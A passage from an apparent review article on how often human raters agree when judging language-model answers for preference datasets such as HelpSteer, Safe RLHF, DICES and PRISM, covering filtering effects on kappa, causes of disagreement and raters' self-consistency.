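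Raters will therefore probably agree less often as a model improves, at least when they compare its answers with each other. A falling agreement rate would not show that they had become careless. Choosing the slightly worse of two good answers does little damage, but the choice matters a great deal when the answers differ by a subtle error in a proof or a drug dose. Anthropic's comparisons date from 2022, and current models can produce answers that few raters could check.

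### One overall choice or two separate ones

A single preference label often has to combine several judgments. Suppose a user asks how to become a serial killer. One answer gives complete, well-organised instructions, and the other refuses and points out the legal risks. Two raters can agree that the first is more helpful and the second safer, and still disagree about which is better overall.

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) measured how much difference it makes to ask about helpfulness and harmlessness separately. Crowdworkers checked each answer for 14 kinds of harm, then ranked the answers to each prompt once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, treating the two as independent questions. In a second exercise with answers from the same round, crowdworkers gave only an overall preference.

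Raters agreed on 61.7% of comparisons when judging overall preference, 69.0% when judging only helpfulness, and 66.5% when judging only safety. Separating the questions therefore reduced disagreement, but most of it remained. Dai and colleagues give no margins of error for these rates.

Researchers also inspected a tenth of the labels. They approved at least 90% when crowdworkers had judged helpfulness and safety separately, and fewer than 80% when crowdworkers had given an overall preference. These figures are probably so much higher than the agreement rates because approval is a more lenient test. An inspector who finds two answers equally good can approve either choice, whereas two raters who each choose between them at random will disagree half the time.

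Giving raters clear priorities may have some of the same effect as asking them separate questions. OpenAI's summary labelers had a list of criteria in rough order of importance, from capturing the essence of the post down to matching its style. For InstructGPT's final evaluations, OpenAI told raters that truthfulness and harmlessness usually outweigh helpfulness, and described the exceptions. Agreement on overall choices was above 70% in both projects, but the raters and tasks differed too much from those in *Safe RLHF* to show that the instructions were responsible.

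Asking raters about helpfulness and harm separately does not guarantee high agreement. Anthropic collected the two kinds of comparisons in separate conversations, and its crowdworkers agreed with the researchers only 63% of the time.

### Agreement after filtering

NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets have much higher agreement figures, largely because of how the company filters the ratings. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a quadratically weighted kappa of 0.890 for 40,476 comparisons. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions took part. Raters needed a relevant degree for science questions, experience as software engineers for code, and fluency for answers in other languages. They could search the web but not consult a language model, and they had to justify each choice in a sentence or two.

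Three to five people rated each pair of answers on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The scale has no zero, so raters could not declare a tie, but they could mark both answers invalid. NVIDIA then discarded every pair that anyone had marked invalid. For each remaining pair, it kept the three ratings closest to each other and removed the pair if those three were more than two points apart.

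Such filters raised agreement in an earlier dataset with the same scale, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024). The weighted kappa of the raw ratings was 0.489. Keeping the three closest ratings and dropping the 10% of pairs with a wide spread raised it to 0.843. Dropping the 22% of remaining pairs whose ratings averaged about zero raised it to 0.878. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), checks by the labelling company raised the kappa for helpfulness scores from 0.465 to 0.706.

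Filtering makes kappa nearly useless as a measure of how well people agree, though it is a reasonable way to prepare training data because it removes pairs on which nobody can be confident of the label. If three raters chose among −3, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3 by rolling a die, their kappa would be zero. If a developer then kept only the pairs on which their ratings lay within two points of each other, 28% of the pairs would remain, and the weighted kappa on those pairs would be 0.83. Removing the pairs whose ratings average about zero would raise it to 0.86.

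With five raters, the limit on the spread has no effect. At least three of any five ratings must favour the same answer, and three ratings on the same side of the scale can never be more than two points apart, so even five random ratings would always pass the filter. The filtered figures would therefore look much the same if NVIDIA's raters had been guessing, although the raw kappa of 0.489 shows that they were not.

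The filters also ensure that the remaining ratings for each pair all favour the same answer. Ratings that favour different answers can lie within two points of each other only if they are all −1 or 1. Such a mixture averages about zero, so NVIDIA leaves the pair out of training. A plain agreement rate on the final training pairs would therefore be 100% by construction. On the 22% of pairs that NVIDIA dropped at this step, even the three most similar raters disagreed about which answer was better.

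*HelpSteer3-Preference* compares its kappa of 0.890 with 0.878 for the older dataset. The fairer comparison is probably with the older dataset's 0.843, because the newer figure includes pairs whose ratings average zero.

In the newer dataset, kappa is between 0.894 and 0.897 for general, scientific and programming questions, but 0.857 for questions in languages other than English. The lower kappa may not reflect more disagreement. A different company supplied the raters for those languages, and they more often called one answer only slightly better. When ratings are close together, raters would differ by less by chance, so the same differences between them give a lower kappa. Judging by the published spread of the preferences, two raters' scores typically differed by about one point on both the general questions and those in other languages.

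### Which figures are comparable

The table puts the margins of error on the same footing, as 95% ranges, where the sources allow it.

| Source | Whose choices | Selection of raters | Close calls | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Labelers and researchers, pairs from one model | Trained and retained partly for agreement with researchers | Left out if either was indifferent | 77% ± 4 |
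| Same | Researchers, pairs from one model | Designed the task | Left out if either was indifferent | 73% ± 8 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Training labelers | Screened, partly for agreement with researchers | Ties encouraged, counting not stated | 72.6% ± 1.5 |
| Same | Held-out labelers | Not screened | Ties encouraged, counting not stated | 77.3% ± 1.3 |
| Bai and colleagues | Crowdworkers and researchers | Chosen for their writing | Crowdworkers' weakest preferences left out | about 63% ± 5 |
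| Dai and colleagues | Crowdworkers, helpfulness only | Hired through a data company | Invalid pairs marked | 69.0% |
| Same | Crowdworkers, safety only | Hired through a data company | Invalid pairs marked | 66.5% |
| Same | Crowdworkers, overall preference | Hired through a data company | Invalid pairs marked | 61.7% |
| Yan and colleagues | Annotators and domain experts | Not stated | Not stated | about 70% |
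| *HelpSteer2-Preference* | Raters, before filtering | Supplied by a labelling company | No tie option | weighted kappa 0.489 |
| Same | Raters, after removal of outliers and wide spreads | Supplied by a labelling company | No tie option | weighted kappa 0.843 |
| *HelpSteer3-Preference* | Raters, after removal of outliers and wide spreads | Specialists for code, science and other languages | No tie option | weighted kappa 0.890 |

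The three rates from Dai and colleagues are the most comparable, because the answers came from the same round of the same project and mainly the question changed. The two rates from Stiennon and colleagues cover the same kind of pair, but the margins of error are too wide to rank labelers against researchers. Ouyang and colleagues' two groups came from the same companies, and their rates differ by more than chance would explain, but the groups may not have rated the same answers.

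The fairest comparison between projects is of Anthropic's 63% with OpenAI's summary labelers, who agreed with researchers 77% of the time on pairs from one model and 73% over the training data. All three figures compare hired raters with the people who designed the task. The gap of 10 to 14 points is larger than sampling error would explain. But Anthropic's workers had less training, fewer rules and a more varied task, and the researchers doubted their own sample, so the gap cannot be attributed to the choice of workers alone.

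The kappas should be compared separately from the other figures in the table. The raw 0.489 is a weighted kappa on a six-point scale, so it isn't equivalent to the 0.46 that corresponds to 73% agreement on a two-way choice, though the numbers are close. The 0.843 and 0.890 were calculated after nearly the same filtering, so they can be compared with each other but with nothing else in the table.

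## Why raters disagree

Agreement rates do not show why raters disagree, so researchers have looked for the causes by reading the pairs of outputs that raters disagreed on, and by varying the task or the material to see how agreement changes.

### Ten causes of conflicting preferences

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied the individual labels behind two datasets. In MultiPref, four people compared each of about 10,000 pairs of answers and could call a tie or say that one answer was slightly or significantly better. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues subtracted one answer's score from the other's to get a preference, and counted a gap of one point as slight and a larger gap as significant. They also restored the pairs with high disagreement that the original release of HelpSteer2 leaves out,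 which brought the total to about 12,000 pairs.

Raters' preferences conflicted on 39% of the pairs of answers in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. A pair counted as conflicting if raters preferred different answers and at least one rater's preference was more than slight. Agreement, measured by quadratically weighted kappa, was 0.268 in MultiPref and 0.389 in HelpSteer2. On 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each answer had at least one rater who significantly preferred it.

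The 39% and 24% are hard to compare, because a larger group is more likely to contain someone who disagrees. If each rater departs from the more popular choice 12% of the time, independently of the others, two raters will disagree on 21% of pairs of responses, three on 32% and four on 40%. Kappa does not change with the number of raters in this way, and it was lower in MultiPref, which also indicates more disagreement there.

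To find the causes of disagreement, the researchers read 100 randomly chosen conflicting pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes in four classes. Three of them then coded 50 new pairs from each dataset to see whether they agreed. A pair could have more than one cause.

| Class | Cause | What divides the raters | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified prompt | The answers follow different but valid readings of the request | 20% | 22% |
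| Style | Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | Paragraphs, lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | Which piece of creative writing is better | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Complexity | How much knowledge to assume | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | Whether to decline because of possible harm | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | Whether to say that the task is impossible | 4% | 4% |
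| Refusals | Comply or refuse | One answer helps and the other declines | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Refuse or refuse | Both answers decline or push back, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Faults in an answer | Whether raters notice a fault, and how much it matters | 14% | 24% |

Someone in MultiPref asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer covered the factors to consider in 356 words, and the other was a 53-word reply that it depends on the person. In HelpSteer2, a user told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. In one answer, the model described itself as robust and scalable, while in the other it displayed a command prompt and waited for input. The user could have meant either, though a programmer would probably expect the command prompt.

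Each column totals a little over 160%. Some of the overlap probably comes from refusals, where a coder could record both the reason for refusing and how the two answers differed. Refusals were far more common in MultiPref, which includes prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data.

The coders did not always agree on why raters disagreed. When only identical sets of causes counted as a match, Cohen's kappa was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. Krippendorff's alpha, which gave partial credit for overlapping sets, was 0.68 for MultiPref and 0.62 for HelpSteer2. Only the 0.68 meets the customary minimum in social science for drawing tentative conclusions.

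### How much of it is taste

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than annotator error. They say factors such as verbosity, complexity and underspecified prompts influence more than 75% of the conflicts. Their figures partly support this, since the coders recorded no faulty answer in 86% of the conflicting pairs from MultiPref and 76% of those from HelpSteer2. The selection rule also removed many close calls, where a rater's choice is most likely to be arbitrary.

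The "errors" in the table are faults in the answers, not mistakes by raters. None of the ten causes covers a rater who misread the prompt or clicked on the wrong side. The coders inferred the causes from the examples, and the paper does not mention asking the raters for their reasons. If a rater's mistake caused a disagreement, a coder would have attributed it to whichever difference between the answers looked most likely to divide people. Such a difference is easy to find, because two answers nearly always differ in length or layout.

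Coding the pairs on which raters agreed would be a useful check. If the answers in those pairs differ just as much in length, length explains little about the conflicts. Zhang and colleagues do not report this comparison.

A missed error can also look like a difference of taste. Suppose a long answer contains a false claim and a short one does not. Two raters notice the error and choose the short answer, while the other two miss it and choose the long one for its detail. A coder who also misses the error will record a disagreement about verbosity. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that errors can be hard to detect and that people may weigh them differently. In one of their examples, a user asks for an algorithm that finds a generator of a multiplicative group, and an answer recommends the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds prime numbers. Raters and coders both need some mathematics to notice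 the mistake.

The 14% and 24% therefore probably underestimate how often a faulty answer contributed to the conflict. They are also imprecise, with 95% ranges of about 9% to 22% and 17% to 33% even if they are based on 100 pairs from each dataset. Where coders recorded both a fault and a difference in length, the data cannot show which decided the raters' choices.

Zhang and colleagues have better evidence that the conflicts are not all random slips. They trained reward models to predict a spread of opinion about each answer instead of a single score. Given one pair of answers with strongly conflicting preferences and one without, the best of these models identified the conflicting pair about 62% of the time on MultiPref and 65% on HelpSteer2. Guessing would give 50%, and ordinary reward models did slightly worse than that. Since a model can partly predict the conflicts from the text, something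 about the prompts and answers must help cause them. Raters may have different tastes, or some may miss an error that others notice.

### Close pairs and clear pairs

Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that agreement depends heavily on how much the two answers differ in quality. They give two examples from OpenAI's data, each a pair of Reddit summaries with 22 votes. In the first pair, both summaries ask whether to revisit childhood places on a road trip across the US or see new ones, and the vote was 11 to 11. The second pair is about someone who is dating a married man. All 22 votes went to the clearer summary, which explains that he is separated but still lives with his wife, and that the writer's friends disapprove. The other summary omits the separation and includes a confusing sentence about what the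 friends see.

The same kind of raters doing the same task can produce very different agreement rates, depending on the mix of pairs they compare. OpenAI's researchers agreed more often on some kinds of summary pairs than on others. Even when two answers are close in overall quality, one may be more complete and the other easier to read, and raters will then split according to which quality they value more.

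Developers could raise agreement by collecting only clear pairs, but their reward models might be less accurate. Gooding and Mansoor trained four reward models on 2,000 comparisons each. One training set had the highest agreement in the data, one had the lowest, one had a range of agreement levels, and one was chosen at random. On 1,267 other comparisons, the model trained on a range of agreement levels was the most accurate, and the model trained on the lowest agreement was clearly the worst.

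The choice of pairs also affected which qualities the models rewarded. Gooding and Mansoor compared the models' scores with expert ratings of news summaries. For factual consistency, the rank correlation was 0.75 for the model trained on the pairs with the highest agreement and 0.35 for the model trained on pairs with a range of agreement. For relevance, the correlations were 0.51 and 0.74. Developers who discard contested pairs as noise may therefore change which qualities their reward model rewards, although this experiment covers only one task and small training sets.

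### Scoring answers one at a time

Many developers prefer comparisons because they expect people to agree more on which of two answers is better than on a score for each. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) tested this in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, using 720 pairs from Anthropic's dataset, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. Their 33 raters, from a graduate computer science course, had an hour of training and deliberately general instructions. Two raters judged each pair twice, once by scoring each answer from 1 to 5 and once by comparing the two answers, with the items in a different order each time.

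The scores also imply a preference, for whichever answer has the higher one, so the researchers could compare the two formats directly:

| | Direct comparison | Preference implied by scores |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters gave the same verdict, including "no preference" | 59% | 54% |
| Same verdict, or at least one rater had no preference | 81% | 86% |
| Weighted kappa | 0.40 | 0.38 |

Neither format has a clear advantage, but the format did affect which items raters disagreed on. Dsouza and Kovatchev called an item ambiguous if the two raters' scores, or their graded preferences, were at least three points apart. The overlap between the ambiguous items in the two formats was only 0.25, on a scale where 1 means the items were the same. Chance would produce an overlap of roughly 0.11 to 0.15. The researchers conclude that difficulty depends more on the design of the task than on the item.

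Two ratings per item are too few to show that different items are hard in different formats. Suppose the same 40% of items are hard in both formats, and two raters disagree sharply on a random quarter of them in each. They would disagree sharply on 10% of all items in each format, close to the rate the researchers observed, and the overlap between formats would be 0.25.

The result is more informative about taste, because the same two people rated each item both times. If firm personal preferences had caused the worst clashes, most of them should have recurred. A rater's verdicts in the two formats matched exactly only 60% of the time, about as often as those of two different raters making direct comparisons (59%). The difference in kappa is bigger, with 0.50 for one person across formats and 0.40 for two people. Some preferences clearly carried over, but much of the apparent difference between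 people may come from changes in the occasion or the question.

### What counts as harmful

Judging harm is harder because raters must apply a policy on what a model may say as well as read the answer. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, trace disagreement about safety to three sources. Raters may misunderstand the task, for example by judging the user's request instead of only the model's reply. The policy may be ambiguous. For example, it may be unclear whether a ban on offensive language applies when a model quotes a slur in a history lesson. Or raters may understand the policy in the same way but hold different values.

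Each cause of disagreement needs a different remedy. Better training and checking can reduce misunderstandings, and a more precise policy can reduce ambiguity. If values differ, someone has to decide whose view the model should follow or how to accommodate several. A majority vote treats all three causes alike. Oesterling and colleagues add that ambiguity and differences in values are often hard to separate, because making a rule more precise can mean taking a side.

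Raters can disagree widely when the criteria are loose, as they did in Anthropic's early red-teaming data. Red teaming means deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) asked crowdworkers to make a model behave badly and then rate their own success from 0 to 4. Three reviewers later rated 1,000 of these conversations on the same scale. Agreement among the attacker and the three reviewers, measured by Fleiss's kappa, was 0.32. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers counted ratings of 3 and 4 as success and lower ratings as failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the attacker.

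Ganguli and colleagues call this poor to fair agreement. The 0.32 understates the agreement, because Fleiss's kappa ignores the order of the ratings. If the reviewers judged about 35% of the attacks successful, the rate attackers reported over the whole dataset, a kappa of 0.55 means they agreed on roughly 80% of conversations. So yes-or-no judgments about whether an attack had worked were, if anything, slightly more consistent than the preferences of OpenAI's contractors, whose agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.46.

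Ganguli and colleagues did not define "harmful", and they did not know whether the crowdworkers had the expertise to evaluate some of the attacks. Someone who knows no chemistry may not be able to tell whether instructions for making methamphetamine would work, and could count fluent nonsense as a serious failure.

### A hundred opinions on one conversation

A large and varied group of raters can disagree widely about whether a conversation is safe. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) recruited 123 people in the US to rate the same 350 conversations, in which others had tried to provoke a chatbot. They removed 19 raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. The remaining 104 answered 16 questions about each conversation, covering harmful content, bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations. A "yes" to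 any question made the rater's overall rating "unsafe". Just over 60% of the overall ratings were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

*GRASP* (2023), a later analysis of the same ratings, reports alphas between about 0.15 and 0.22 among raters of the same race, gender or age group. An alpha of 0.175, near the middle of that range, means two raters gave the same overall label to about 57% of conversations, compared with 47% expected by chance.

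The researchers probably lowered agreement by counting a conversation as unsafe if a rater answered "yes" to any of the 16 questions. If a rater wrongly answers "yes" to each question 2% of the time, and these mistakes are independent, that rater will call 28% of safe conversations unsafe. Reading each question slightly more strictly would have a similar effect.

Demographic groups explain little of the disagreement, most of which is between people in the same group. Alpha was 0.187 among men and 0.175 between men and women. White raters agreed slightly less with each other (0.145) than with everyone else (0.159). Combinations of traits made a bigger difference, with an alpha of 0.218 among White men and 0.114 among White women. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023), a statistical analysis of the wider DICES data, also found that race, gender and age affect ratings in combination,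 and that their influence depends on how harmful the conversation is. But even Latine women, the most consistent group in *GRASP*, reached only 0.238.

A trust and safety expert also labelled each conversation, and five other experts checked the label. The experts disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34% of conversations. On 30% the experts said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe", and on 4% the reverse. Random slips would mostly cancel out among 104 people, so they cannot explain such a lopsided result. Either most of the crowd overlooked dangers that the experts saw, or the experts were enforcing rules that most people do not associate with safety, such as the one against promoting brands and celebrities. Aroyo and colleagues say more work is needed to separate sincere differences of belief from errors and poor task design.

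### Three psychiatrists and one rubric

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, asked whether trained specialists would agree more. They wrote messages from imaginary users with mental health problems, varying how severe the problem was and how openly the user described it. Four models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, each answered 90 of these messages. Three certified psychiatrists spent 90 minutes discussing eight five-point rating scales and practising together. They then used the scales to rate all 360 answers, without knowing which model had written each one.

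The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in the ratings comes from real differences between the answers rather than from the raters or chance. By a common convention, values below 0.40 are poor.

| Scale (5 is always best) | Intraclass correlation | Mean, psychiatrist A | Mean, psychiatrist B | Mean, psychiatrist C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
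| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Practical next steps | 0.274 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

These correlations are very low, but the psychiatrists could still have usually given similar ratings. Most harm ratings were near the top of the scale, and when answers get nearly the same rating, small disagreements between raters make up most of the variation. The statistic is also lower when one rater is consistently stricter than the others, even if they all rank the answers in the same order.

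Jafari and colleagues also measured how far, on average, the ratings of each answer were from their mean. If two psychiatrists give a 4 and the third a 5, the average distance is 0.44. If they give a 3, a 4 and a 5, it is 0.67. By topic, it ranged from 0.46 for ADHD to 0.60 for both suicidal thoughts and hallucinations, and it was 0.57 for self-harm.

The researchers stress that experts disagreed most on the topics where safety mattered most. The difference between the suicide and ADHD topics is probably real but small, at 0.14 points, with a 95% range of 0.02 to 0.26. Comparing two topics near the extremes out of ten also makes a significant result more likely to appear by chance.

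In interviews afterwards, the psychiatrists described different outlooks. Psychiatrist A asked first whether an answer could hurt someone, and was lenient if it could not. B cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help, and saw a cold but safe answer as a failure. C focused on the user's culture and circumstances, which a model cannot know, and so expected it to state its limits. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement comes from coherent clinical philosophies rather than measurement error, and that further calibration would not resolve it.

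The scale for boundaries is the main example. Rater C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 answers, including 163 of the 170 that rater A rated 4. C gave high marks only if the answer reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the answer did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

Both views are reasonable, but the written rubric supports C's. It requires a "clear role statement" for a 4, so an answer without one should not get a 4. At least some of A's ratings therefore look like errors by the study's own standard. The rubric also has a gap. A 2 describes an answer that has no disclaimer and also oversteps into diagnosis or treatment, so an answer that has no disclaimer but is otherwise careful has no obvious score. A clearer rubric could have settled much of this disagreement even if no rater changed their views.

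The harm ratings are also hard to reconcile with the paper's account of the three outlooks. Jafari and colleagues say that C saw the answers as more harmful than the others did, but on their rubric a 5 means no foreseeable harm. C's averages of 4.73 and 4.78 were the highest, so C apparently saw the least harm. The interviews may not settle the question either because, as Oesterling and colleagues point out, people often cannot report accurately how they reached a decision and may construct a reason afterwards.

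The psychiatrists' differences are too consistent to be slips, especially on boundaries and empathy. But each of them rated every answer only once, so the study did not measure how much their own ratings would change from day to day. It also included only three people, all trained in the US.

### What instructions and expertise can change

Some recent harm ratings are much more consistent. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) reports kappas between 0.64 and 1.00 for ratings of answers in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. Depending on the language, raters disagreed in only 2.5% to 4.7% of cases about whether content was harmful. They disagreed more often about helpfulness and comprehension, in 3.1% to 9.6% of cases. The paper attributes the consistency across languages to clear guidelines.

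That explanation is plausible, but the study did not compare clear guidelines with vague ones. Its perfect agreement on refusals is also partly due to the procedure, because software flagged the refusals before people checked them. Still, the results show that harm is not always harder to judge than helpfulness. People can agree closely when they share a definition and most cases either clearly meet it or clearly don't.

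Expertise does not give raters that shared definition. The psychiatrists knew far more about mental health than most people, yet they differed over how much a model should disclose about itself, a question that medical knowledge does not settle. Experts can also disagree widely in computer security, where there might seem to be less room for opinion. In *An Evaluation of the Semantic Understanding Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2026), a study of the code that attackers send to websites, experts' total scores at first had weighted kappas of only 0.22 to 0.41. On completeness, one of the three parts of the score, the unweighted kappas ranged from −0.02 to 0.29.

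After calibration, the kappas for the total score rose to between 0.93 and 0.97. According to the paper, these figures reflect convergence on disputed cases and are not equivalent to an independent check. On separate validation data, the intraclass correlation after calibration was 0.72 for one batch and 0.74 for another, and 0.59 when a fourth expert rated the material again. These much lower figures are a better guide to how consistently experts will rate new answers, but they still suggest that experts who work out a common standard can apply it to cases they have not discussed.

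## Whether a rater gives the same rating twice

A rater's self-consistency, or intra-annotator agreement, is how often they give the same item the same judgment on different occasions. Asking raters to compare the same two answers again helps separate differences of taste from guesses and slips, because people tend to repeat a firm preference but not a guess or a slip.

Self-consistency shows how much of the disagreement between people is really disagreement. Suppose that each rater has a personal probability *q* of choosing answer A from a given pair, and that choices on different occasions are independent. A rater then repeats a choice with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)². If *s* is the average of this over all raters, and *a* is the agreement rate between different raters, then

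s − a = 2 × (variance of q among the raters)

The disagreement between two people, 1 − *a*, therefore has two parts. The first, 1 − *s*, would arise even if one person rated the pair twice. The second, *s* − *a*, comes from lasting differences between people. If half the raters always prefer A and half always prefer B, *s* is 100%, *a* is 50%, and all the disagreement comes from lasting differences. If everyone flips a coin, both rates are 50% and none of the disagreement comes from lasting differences. If raters remember their first answer and repeat it, the measured *s* will be too high.

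### Repeated choices between two answers

Researchers have published few figures on how often raters give the same preference label twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people compared two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history, one from a model with access to notes about the person's life and one from the same model without the notes. Ten participants judged some of the pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases (68%). The rate was 74% when they had first called an answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better.

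That 68% is in the middle of the range of agreement rates between different people in the main preference datasets. Differences in taste between people cannot explain why it is not higher, and the participants presumably knew what they had wanted from their own questions. If each person has a fixed preference and is equally likely to choose against it on every pair, the earlier formula for independent errors implies that they do so in 20% of choices.

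The sample is small, though, so the 95% range is wide, at about 57% to 78%, and it would be wider if the ten people differed in consistency. The gap between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance. Some of the 24 mismatches may be changes to "about the same" rather than reversals.

Clear rules probably make choices more repeatable. In *Soft Measures for Extracting Causal Collective Intelligence* (2024), raters picked the better of two sets of cause-and-effect claims extracted from a text. They followed four written rules, one of which was to prefer claims that used only concepts found in the text. Their self-consistency was 90.5%, and the published vote shares imply that two different raters agreed about 80% of the time. If so, about half of the disagreement between raters would have arisen even if one rater had judged the same pair twice.

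### Repeated labels in other tasks

The best evidence on how self-consistency compares with agreement between raters comes from other kinds of text labelling. In *Consistency is Key* (2023), Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues asked crowdworkers to label 50 items in each of four tasks, and to label them again two weeks later. Sixteen people completed both rounds. The last column below applies the split described above.

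| Task | Two people agree | One person repeats the label | Share of disagreement that one person would also produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a text offensive? | 68.3% | 74.4% | 81% |
| Is its sentiment positive, negative or objective? | 63.6% | 69.2% | 85% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 58.6% | 72.6% | 66% |
| Does an expression refer to something? | 76.2% | 80.5% | 82% |
| All four | 66.7% | 74.2% | 77% |

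People therefore disagreed with themselves about three quarters as often as they disagreed with each other. The researchers chose items on which earlier annotators had disagreed, so both kinds of agreement would probably be higher on ordinary items. Even the most consistent person repeated only 81.5% of their labels, so the instability did not come from a few careless workers. An earlier study of hate speech by Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023), *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, found almost the same average self-agreement, 74.5%, over a similar interval.

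Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues found the largest gap between raters' self-consistency and their agreement with each other when raters judged whether one sentence follows from another. People seem to have lasting differences over what counts as following, although the task sounds more objective than judging offence. The researchers had expected people to hold steadier personal views about offence and sentiment than about the two linguistic tasks.

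The team also proposed using the two rates to diagnose individual items. Raters who disagree with each other but repeat their own ratings would indicate a matter of perspective, while low rates on both measures would indicate an ambiguous item or poor work. To test this, two researchers labelled each item subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. Their labels did not predict either rate. The test was weak because the two researchers barely agreed with each other on some tasks, with kappas from 0.02 to 0.47. Each item's self-consistency estimate also has a margin of error of about 20 points, because it rests on sixteen repeats.

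Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues searched the main archive of language-processing research and found that only 56 of more than 80,000 papers reported whether raters were consistent with themselves. In many of the 56, raters saw the repeated items within the same session, when they may still have remembered their answers. Two compared different intervals between ratings, and in both, consistency fell as the interval grew.

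Raters can be much more consistent with themselves when a task has firm conventions. In *Correction as Annotation* (2026), an expert in medieval Latin assigned grammatical labels to recurring phrases weeks or months apart, and the labels matched at least 99% of the time. The paper treats this as an upper bound because repeated formulas are the easiest material to label consistently. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), an expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and named each segment's function. When the expert repeated the task months later, the divisions fell in much the same places but the names differed.

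Raters may also be more consistent when asked to describe outputs than when asked which they prefer. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored the similarity of two model answers on a five-point scale, then scored some pairs again in reverse order after a long delay. Their scores changed by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on average. Any change is at least one point, so they gave the same score at least two thirds of the time.

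In *LLM Teacher-Student Framework for Text Classification With No Manually Annotated Data* (2024), one person sorted news articles by topic twice, and the two rounds agreed with an alpha of about 0.80. GPT-4o reached 0.93, which makes it more consistent but not necessarily more accurate, since a model can repeat the same mistake every time.

### Looking for repeats in existing datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two existing datasets. In the first, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), people wrote their own prompts and scored the answers with a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a number from 1 to 100 without showing it to them. In the second, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people saw the same 150 prompts without answers and scored them for harm, from 0 for a question about the weather to 100 for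 a request for help with child trafficking.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of similar items that the same person had scored. They measured similarity with an embedding model, which converts texts into lists of numbers so that a program can compare their meanings. Pairs needed a similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM, or 0.7 in PluriHarms, where nobody scored the same prompt twice. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the two scores differed by 15 points or more, which was true of 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%).

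Both percentages probably overstate how often people contradicted themselves. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM had identical answers, so people may have scored some of the others differently because the answers differed. The 673 pairs in PluriHarms come from seven pairs of prompts, each scored by up to 100 people. In four of the seven, Ghafouri and colleagues thought one prompt was more harmful than the other. In one of these four, one prompt asks how to win the trust of children under 12 online, and the other asks the same about teenagers. About 106 of the 240 differences in score were in the direction they expected, by the definitions in the paper's appendix. If these are not counted as inconsistent, the inconsistent share falls from 36% to about 20%.

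They also report that the typical PRISM participant was inconsistent on 56% of similar pairs. This figure seems to come from a much larger pool of about 44,000 pairs, matched on the prompts alone. Participants usually scored several different answers to each prompt, so large differences in score are expected.

### Forty-four repeated scores

For a stricter test, Ghafouri and colleagues kept only the inconsistent PRISM pairs with the same prompt, the same answer and the same model. This left 44 cases, with an average difference of 35 points. In the most extreme, one person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the message "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers sorted the 44 cases into four categories:

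| Category | Explanation | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no real opinion | 25 (57%) | A correct explanation of geocaching rules: 89 and 15 |
| Constructed preference | The rater forms an opinion on the spot, depending on what comes to mind | 14 (32%) | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | The rater misreads the answer or misunderstands the task | 4 (9%) | A reply that only repeats the user's words: 47 and 1 |
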